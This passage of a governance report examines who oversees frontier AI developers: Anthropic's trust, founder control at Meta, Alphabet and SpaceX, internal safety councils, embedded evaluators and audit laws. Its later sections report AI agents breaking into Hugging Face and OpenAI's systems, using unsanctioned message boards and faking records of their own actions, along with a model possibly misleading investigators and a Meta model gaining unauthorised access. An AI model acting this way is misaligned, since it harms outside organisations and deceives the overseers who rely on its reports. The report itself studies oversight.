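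Anthropic has also planned for someone else getting the trust's share. According to The Standard, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in Anthropic's charter. They would then owe only the loose balancing duty that applies at any public benefit corporation.

### Is the trust powerless?

Critics raised this possibility long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders could override the trustees and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many stockholders it would take. If the threshold was low enough, a few large investors might have been able to abolish the trust whenever they objected to its decisions. Nobody outside the company could rule this out, so Anthropic was asking the public to trust a safeguard without knowing how strong it was.

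The new threshold addresses part of this criticism, since the trust has considerable power in relation to outside investors. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but they can't dissolve the trust unless every founder agrees, and business partners mostly own non-voting stock.

As of 7 October, according to loops, Anthropic still hadn't published the agreement that governs the trust, or a separate voting agreement that loops thought might bind the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust could have even less freedom than its formal share of the seats suggests. It's hard to see why the basic rules of a body that exists to protect the public should be private, though Anthropic's commercial partners may have a good reason for wanting some of their contracts to stay private.

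Anthropic's defence is that nobody knows yet how to design a body like this. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others. Morley and colleagues argue that a new institution needs some way to correct its mistakes, and that trustees should be accountable as well as independent. This is a fair point, because trustees whom nobody could remove might become careless, or obsessed with an issue that had little to do with AI, and the people they were supposed to protect would have no remedy.

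The defence justifies having a failsafe, but not giving it to the founders. The trustees' job includes watching managers, and managers are among the seven people who can now start the process of removing trustees. A court or a state attorney general, for example, could have held that power instead, or the rules could have excluded anyone who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic might reply that the founders care more about its mission than a judge or an elected official would. That may be true today, but the reply relies on the founders' good intentions, which the trust was supposed to make less important.

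The underlying disagreement is about what the trust is for. The design is fairly strong if the trust is meant to stop investors from pushing well-meaning founders into reckless decisions, because the founders and the trust can together elect the whole board, and outside stockholders can't force either of them out. It is much weaker if the trust is meant to stop the founders themselves from making a reckless decision, since the trustees are certain to control only three seats and keep their role only as long as one founder wants them to.

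Anthropic's 2023 announcement supports both readings. In it, Anthropic described stockholders as the main source of pressure on directors, but also wanted the trust to make sure that the company's leaders had the right incentives. Anthropic's president has praised the trustees for their work during the trust's "formative period", and good relations between them probably help the trustees learn what is going on inside the company. In Adams and Ferreira's model, managers tell a friendly overseer more than a strict one. The trust may therefore be most useful as an adviser that managers want to listen to, with enough votes on the board that they would be uncomfortable ignoring it.

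## What oversight exists where a founder or parent company controls the votes?

Anthropic's founders hold slightly more than half of its general votes, but a trust chooses some of the directors. Google, Meta and xAI have no similar trust. Their boards answer to stockholders, and at each company one or two founders hold most of the votes. Microsoft has no controlling owner, but its AI work is one part of a very large company whose board has much else to oversee.

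### Who can remove an independent director

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (xAI's owner) each have a class of shares with ten votes per share, and their founders own most of that class. The shares the public buys carry one vote or none.

Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes at Alphabet and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Stockholders elect every director each year and can remove any of them without giving a reason. If the two founders agree, they can replace any of the seven directors whom Alphabet counts as independent. If they disagree, the holders of the other 47.3% decide. Neither founder is chief executive, so they could also oversee management themselves, with more power than any committee.

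Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. He is also both chairman and chief executive. He owns only about 14% of the company's economic value, according to a shareholder proposal on an investor network's website (PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*).

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, Mark Zuckerberg's votes could have elected every director even if all the other stockholders had objected. In *Meta AGM Results*, the investor newsletter corpgov recalculated the results without his shares, and support for Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, fell to 56.3%. A proposal to give every share one vote won 26.5% of all votes, including Zuckerberg's. Based on the attendance that Meta (2026) reported, that was more than three-quarters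 of the votes other than his.

Even with more power, outside investors wouldn't necessarily demand safer AI. A proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data in AI won 10.2% of all votes, or only about a third of those that weren't Zuckerberg's.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX even more tightly. He had 85.1% of the votes before the company's stock-market listing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Holders of the ten-vote shares alone elect 51% of the directors, and they keep that right as long as one such share exists, which the Council of Institutional Investors (2026) complained about in a letter to the company. Only those holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Since he has most of their votes, he would have to vote for his own removal, Fortune (2026) noted.

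| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of the votes | Independent directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | 52.7% | 7 of 10 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 11 of 12 |
| SpaceX | Musk | 85.1% before listing | Required only on the audit committee |
| Microsoft | Nobody | – | Most of the board |

Meta and SpaceX are both controlled companies, so neither needs a majority of independent directors. Meta has an independent majority anyway, and The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* cited that precedent when it reported SpaceX's exemption.

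Independent directors at such companies can still ask awkward questions, vote no or resign in public. They also have some legal reason to pay attention. Meta's current and former directors and officers agreed to a $190 million settlement in November 2025 over claims that the board had failed to oversee Zuckerberg on privacy, the second-largest settlement of its kind, according to the proposal on PRI's website. But independent directors can't outvote a controller determined to release a model, because he can replace them at the next annual meeting or sooner.

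Directors can also count as independent despite close business ties to the company. Meta paid the chip company Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, while Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board, which he left in May 2026. The board judged him independent, and he served on the committee that oversees compliance in generative AI. At Alphabet, John Doerr and Ram Shriram count as independent, although they invested in Google at its start and have been directors since the 1990s.

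### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

The British AI company DeepMind tried for years to put its most powerful technology beyond the control of a single company. When its founders sold it to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. A 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843* described an agreement that would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, but did not establish how the board would work in practice.

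DeepMind's founders also negotiated for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that one corporation shouldn't control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that spring. Alphabet had recently written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind couldn't easily leave an owner that covered its losses, and Google had little reason to give up control of research it had paid so much for.

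The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary generally run it for its parent, so a promise of autonomy is weak unless the parent has signed an agreement that others can enforce. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made DeepMind's separation from Google even less likely.

DeepMind had more success with a narrower experiment in 2016, when it appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to review its health business, which handled British patients' records. The panel, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, could question staff, commission its own technical and legal advice, and publish its findings. In its 2018 report, the panel pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google.

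The panel couldn't block anything, but it had better access and more freedom to speak than most of the overseers in this report. It lasted only about two years, ending after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that its main health team would move into Google. The parent company could end the panel's work by reorganising the business under review, without having to overrule the reviewers.

Google's next outside body did much worse and never met. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April. The council would only have given advice, so dissolving it removed no check on management,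 but employees had again shown that they could defeat an oversight body.

### Google's internal councils

Google now relies mainly on committees of its own managers. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against the company's AI principles. Its co-chairs have been the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads a second council on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, co-chairs a third body, the Trust and Compliance Council, which covers the whole company.

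On paper, these councils can stop a launch. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the listed levels of dangerous capability can't go on general release until the appropriate internal body accepts the case for its safety. That gives the councils a veto similar to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

But the people on Google's councils report to the managers who want to release the models. Ibrahim and Legg work for Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and he works for Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Managers can also change the standards the councils apply. In February 2025, for example, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

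Insiders understand the AI models and hear about problems without waiting for a quarterly briefing. In Adams and Ferreira's model, managers also tell friendly overseers more. But insiders who repeatedly delay products may harm their careers, so the councils are probably better at catching mistakes than at resisting Pichai or Hassabis.

Alphabet's board, the next level up, created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met once that year. It can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to records and employees, and can hire outside advisers without management's consent. Its published duties cover legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, but don't mention dangerous AI capabilities or a power to halt a release.

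The three members of Alphabet's risk committee also make up its audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025. When stockholders proposed that the board formally oversee AI, Alphabet replied that the whole board already does so and has "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". The board is unusually technical. Its chair, John Hennessy, is a distinguished computer scientist, and another director, Frances Arnold, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, but neither sits on the risk committee. The proposal failed in June 2026, as did the nine others from stockholders.

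### Meta's Oversight Board, and who reviews its models

Meta's Oversight Board is one of the most independent oversight bodies in the technology industry, but it reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rather than the safety of its AI. The board began taking cases in 2020 and has about 20 members, including judges, journalists and human rights experts.

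Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust, so it can't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the members' salaries. Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how she decides cases. Meta must carry out the board's decisions on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

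The Oversight Board has used its independence to criticise Meta. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the suspension was indefinite, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained that April that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but although it could rule on individual posts under the new rules, it couldn't restore the previous rules.

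The Oversight Board hears cases about AI-generated images because people post them, but it has no power over how Meta trains or tests models, or when Meta releases them. Even the board's work on posted content depends on future funding from Meta, which could let the board shrink by not renewing it.

Meta's corporate board divides responsibility for AI models. The audit and privacy committee oversees compliance in "generative AI", along with accounting, cybersecurity and young users' safety, among other subjects. The risk and strategy committee considers new technology and products, and advises on the "balancing of strategic and growth initiatives with our risk exposures". The full board oversees the company's investment in its most advanced models. Meta assigns no committee to review whether such a model could cause a catastrophe.

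The risk and strategy committee comes closest, though its mandate is unusually explicit about mixing objectives. It was created in June 2025 and met twice that year. One of its four members, the investor Marc Andreessen, has called preventable deaths from delays to AI "a form of murder", and his firm invests in AI companies. He may be a well-informed adviser on strategy, but stockholders worried about dangerous models would probably also want a member who takes the opposite view.

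Directors' pay gives them another reason to care about growth. Outside directors who join Meta's board between annual meetings receive stock worth $1 million, plus an annual grant of $375,000. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that such pay could draw their attention towards the share price.

Managers decide whether to release a model. Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The team can block a launch, but Zuckerberg can overrule or replace its members.

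### Microsoft's deployment reviews

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. The arrangement was unusual because each company could question the other's plans. This was apparently the safety board that Mira Murati mentioned in her testimony about Altman.

A review board can't stop a release that nobody submits to it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Outsiders learned of the breach only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about it in 2024. Microsoft denied that it had used the model, then confirmed that it had.

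Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework gives the executives in charge of AI governance, or people they appoint, the final decision on advanced models the company builds itself. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets rules and reviews sensitive uses, and a committee of the company's board oversees AI policy along with environmental and social issues.

Microsoft's directors have more protection than Meta's, since no single stockholder can dismiss them. They still have a duty to stockholders as a whole, and because Microsoft sells software, cloud computing and games as well as AI, they would have to divide their attention between a dangerous model and the rest of the business. But with so many sources of income, Microsoft can afford to delay one model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

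### xAI loses its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. The company had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI didn't announce the change, which CNBC found in state records more than a year later.

Losing its benefit corporation status probably changed xAI's conduct very little, because the duty to balance profit with other interests is so loose. But the change removed a legal reason for directors to put safety ahead of profit, and because xAI kept the change secret, outsiders continued to credit it with a commitment it had dropped.

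SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (The Next Web (2026)). xAI's managers now answer to a board that also oversees rockets and satellites. An investor group, SOC, complained that SpaceX's June filing didn't disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and March, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SOC owns no SpaceX stock and has criticised the company before. If its complaint is right, SpaceX didn't tell its new stockholders that many of the people best placed to challenge Musk on AI had left.

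### What the developers promise, and what they do

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 criteria to grade the safety policies of 12 developers against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The governance criteria covered who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, the board's role and what the company tells the public.

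| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with a charity or trust above them, scored highest of these six on governance, followed by Microsoft. This fits the idea that controlled companies promise less oversight, but six companies are too few to show that control is the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic may write more detailed policies because safety is a larger part of their public image.

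Stelling and colleagues stress that the scores measure what companies write, not what they do. A company that breaks detailed promises still scores well, and a vague policy scores badly even if the company conducts good reviews. Google DeepMind has several working councils but lost marks for phrases that left it free to do nothing. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is based on a policy from May 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

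xAI shows how far documents and conduct can diverge. Its policy promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. An earlier draft had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final policy, published the next month, no longer contained them. Google had a milder lapse in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its report on the model.

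California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy. Meta earned that much every three minutes in 2025, so the fine matters mainly for the embarrassment it causes and the evidence it produces.

The controlled companies did not all behave alike in 2026. In January, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. xAI restricted the feature only after public anger and investigations in several countries. Meta held back a Muse model, and Zuckerberg said in September that it had done so over safety and security concerns. The delay counts in Meta's favour, but it is stronger evidence about his judgment than about his overseers, because he could have made or reversed the decision alone.

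Launch reviews like Meta's come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the one in which a Meta model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. OpenAI's SSC has the same weakness, so the problem isn't limited to companies with a controlling founder.

### The case for a single controller

Supporters of founder control argue that someone must be able to make hard decisions quickly. Alphabet's board credits its share structure with giving the company stability and flexibility, and Meta's board says that Zuckerberg's control lets it focus on the long term. If a test showed that a model was dangerous, Zuckerberg could withdraw it the same day. He wouldn't have to persuade a committee, and investors angry about the lost revenue couldn't remove him.

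The OpenAI board's defeat in 2023 supports part of this argument, because a controlling founder is much harder for a board to defeat than OpenAI's chief executive was. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling founder also runs the company, so he has both formal and real authority.

A founder who controls the votes can withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but only if they want to, and they can approve one just as quickly. Divided oversight slows both decisions. The delay is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. It would be harmful in an emergency, such as when a model is already causing harm, but a company can give one person the power to stop a model without the power to release it.

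It's also unclear to whom a controller is accountable. Having his own money in the company doesn't make him count harm to the public. In the earlier example, an owner who considered only the company's losses would delay a model when the chance of disaster was above 10%. That threshold is the same whether he owns all of the company or 14% of it, because his stake determines his share of both the cost of delay and the company's losses from a disaster.

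Owning only 14% of Meta gives Zuckerberg more room to follow his own convictions, since other stockholders bear most of the financial cost. He could hold back a profitable model that worried him, or rush one out because he wanted Meta to build superintelligence first. Stockholders could do little about either choice unless he broke the law.

Governments can require a controlling shareholder to share power. Under a 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Meta had to create an independent privacy committee, accept regular reviews by an outside assessor and limit Zuckerberg's power to remove the committee's members. Meta's audit and privacy committee now does the privacy committee's work and also oversees compliance in generative AI. But the settlement protects the committee's members because of their role in privacy, and it doesn't require anyone to assess whether Meta's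 models are safe to release.

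## How independent are the auditors and officials appointed to watch AI developers?

A regulator ordered Meta to accept an outside assessor for privacy, but outsiders who check AI developers on safety have mostly done so at the developer's invitation. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require independent audits, and six companies promised the White House they would submit to outside evaluation.

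Auditors and appointed officials don't sit on the board or report to the chief executive, but their independence still depends, as directors' does, on who chooses and pays them, who gives them information, and what else they are supposed to serve.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and some also examine how the developer manages the risks. Embedded evaluators have ongoing access inside the company, much like employees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

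Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

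Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. METR might have got worse terms. Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks.

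Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter more than the laptops, because an evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk to her. OpenAI's dismissed researchers warned that their colleagues were afraid to talk.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

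Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, doesn't fit this definition neatly, because it has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and so makes more money when Claude sells well. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it does depend on Anthropic operationally, since its staff at Anthropic work on the company's computers in its offices.

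A month later, OpenAI signed its own agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. thezvi praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its promise to the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access. thezvi took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge.

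The people qualified to evaluate AI developers also tend to know each other. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a competitor. METR began inside a research group founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Neither tie means the evaluator will be lenient, and Goodfire's might make it harsher on OpenAI. But excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few evaluators.

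Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate between posts. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents and still leave some unread.

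Another difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Even so, they can become too friendly with the people they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. METR has less protection than those examiners had, because its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

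### What OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face attack

METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer, on much worse terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its access in unusual detail.

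| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, from October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Three people, for six days | Six people, with continuing access |
| Subject | Seven questions about an 18-day period | Risks, incidents and practices |
| Information | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with staff | Roughly what the company's risk assessors can see |
| What the company can remove from the report | Any non-public information, except the basic terms of the work | Narrowly defined categories |

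OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, since many of the test's tasks were impossible, but the answer was also likely to make the company look better.

The agreement allowed METR to explain what the agents did, but it left out questions whose answers would have told the public more about how OpenAI's management controlled them. The investigators didn't assess whether the company's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. They also didn't cover the message boards that agents had been using without permission since May, or the agents' further break-ins at OpenAI's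 own systems after 13 July.

METR had recently published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to run the models involved, try to reproduce their behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, it got the interviews and eventually most of the transcripts. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and its remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

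METR had about 285 transcripts by the end of its first visit. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR warned in its draft that this set probably covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI later checked and put the figure at roughly 30%. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

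The extra data changed METR's findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully faked some records of their own actions, which it found in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data, but it could have refused, and METR's report would then have missed one of the most worrying parts of the incident.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them because three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. So METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, though it made up only about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

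OpenAI commented on drafts of METR's report four times before publication. METR's private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. As a safeguard, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers can't check that, but the statement gave OpenAI a reason not to remove too much.

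In the most revealing passage, a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR admitted more than most auditors would have, and it stands by its main findings.

The footnote also shows why refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. METR can raise money from donors, but only a handful of companies can give it access to the most advanced models. Embedding staff in a company could increase this dependence, because the evaluator would have more to lose from a quarrel than if it only made short visits. A written right to publish reduces the problem, as long as the company can't end the arrangement over a harsh report.

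One commenter on METR's report, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI entirely for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it for serious incidents. The NTSB can demand evidence and publish its own conclusions even if the manufacturer objects, and it doesn't need the manufacturer's invitation to investigate again.

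### Auditors required by law

Illinois will be the first of the three states with laws on advanced AI to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). As of that month, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those states only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

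From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to be audited every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of advanced AI and must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

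These rules prevent the crudest kinds of corruption. But suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years. The developer can't pay the firm less for a critical report, but it can hire a different firm next year, and the first firm would lose the $27 million it hoped to earn over the remaining nine years. This resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, where false audit reports were common. Gujarat at least made factories change auditors every three years, while the Illinois audit rules have no such requirement.

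The auditor's main job is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and bans materially false statements about those risks. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If a developer's plan tolerates a high level of risk and the developer follows it, the developer could still pass the audit.

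Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but there is no agreement on what a competent AI audit involves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited check of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do such audits, so they have an interest in audits being demanding, but they are also among the few people who know how to do them.

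Under the Illinois law, a developer must give auditors all the material reasonably necessary for their work, but it may make them read it on the premises and restrict copying or note-taking. These limits make sense for information that could help someone steal a model, but they also make it harder for an auditor to show later that the company misled her.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The officials can ask to see the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that copy too. So the auditor will usually know more than the officials who could act on the findings.

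The law's less noticed rules on employee reporting might help boards more. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers must set up an anonymous way for employees to report concerns and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of those reports. This would give directors a regular source of bad news besides management's presentations, although the company would still write the summary.

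California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register like this would help if it allowed a state to ban bad auditors, but it wouldn't require developers to hire good ones.

Some developers want outside checks to be compulsory. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules and mandatory third-party testing, and argued that Anthropic's Mythos model had proved that AI had become a tool of national strategic importance. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic already has METR inside the company, so a testing law would be a small burden for it and a large one for less careful rivals. Amodei's argument could still be sound even if the law would favour Anthropic in this way. Whether a developer supports letting someone else choose its auditor would be a better test of its sincerity.

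### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for the subject. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mostly risk embarrassment and the president's disapproval.

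The promise of a board committee could make the most difference at Meta and xAI, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees. But the founders who control Meta and xAI could replace any committee member who objected to a release.

The accord's promise of an outside auditor has already had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the accord when they announced their evaluators. But the promise may also have set a lower standard for OpenAI than Altman's pledge 17 days earlier.

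Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies and oversees the body that inspects their auditors, so he knows better than most officials how auditors behave when the companies they audit are their clients.

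Developers don't choose or pay Clayton, which makes him more independent of them than METR or an Illinois auditor. But he depends on the president, who can dismiss him. The accord also gives him no right to demand documents or stop a release. The government can put pressure on companies in other ways, but it doesn't always do so for safety. For example, it put pressure on Anthropic when the company refused to allow the Pentagon some uses of its models.

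### Can a government that wants faster AI watch for danger?

The Trump administration has been open about wanting AI to advance quickly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race for global dominance and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. On the day the accord was signed, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, particularly start-ups.

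There is also a safety argument for the administration's position. American officials can't inspect Chinese models or delay their release, so if strict rules let Chinese developers take the lead, the most dangerous models might be outside American oversight. Managers can make a similar argument to boards about rival companies. The argument could be right, but officials, like boards, need a way to check it.

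A government's one big advantage over a board is that it's supposed to care about harm to everyone. An official who wants the benefits of AI can still watch for its dangers, as long as she weighs both. But officials can see investment, exports and a lead over China long before they can see whether they have prevented a disaster. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, officials will tend to put their effort into the results that voters and the president can measure.

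The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models for the US government. When the Commerce Department reorganised the center in 2025, it also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These two jobs could conflict. If the center found that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could use that finding to justify regulation.

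Congress has separated the jobs of promoting and regulating an industry before, but a narrower mandate doesn't help much if the overseer still relies on the company for expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics said that promotion had weakened its safety work. In 1996 Congress also removed the promotion of air travel from the main duties of the Federal Aviation Administration. That didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes two decades later, partly because the agency had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane.

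A federal safety agency for AI would face the same shortage of independent experts. Almost everyone who understands the most advanced models works for a developer, used to work for one, or needs a developer's permission to study them. The government could pay for more experts and give them a legal right to access the models, which no private evaluator has, but the administration has so far preferred voluntary promises.

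### Licensed private overseers

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, offered a compromise in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would license private organisations to write safety standards and check whether developers met them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate would be protected from some lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. The government would review the private organisations and could revoke their licences.

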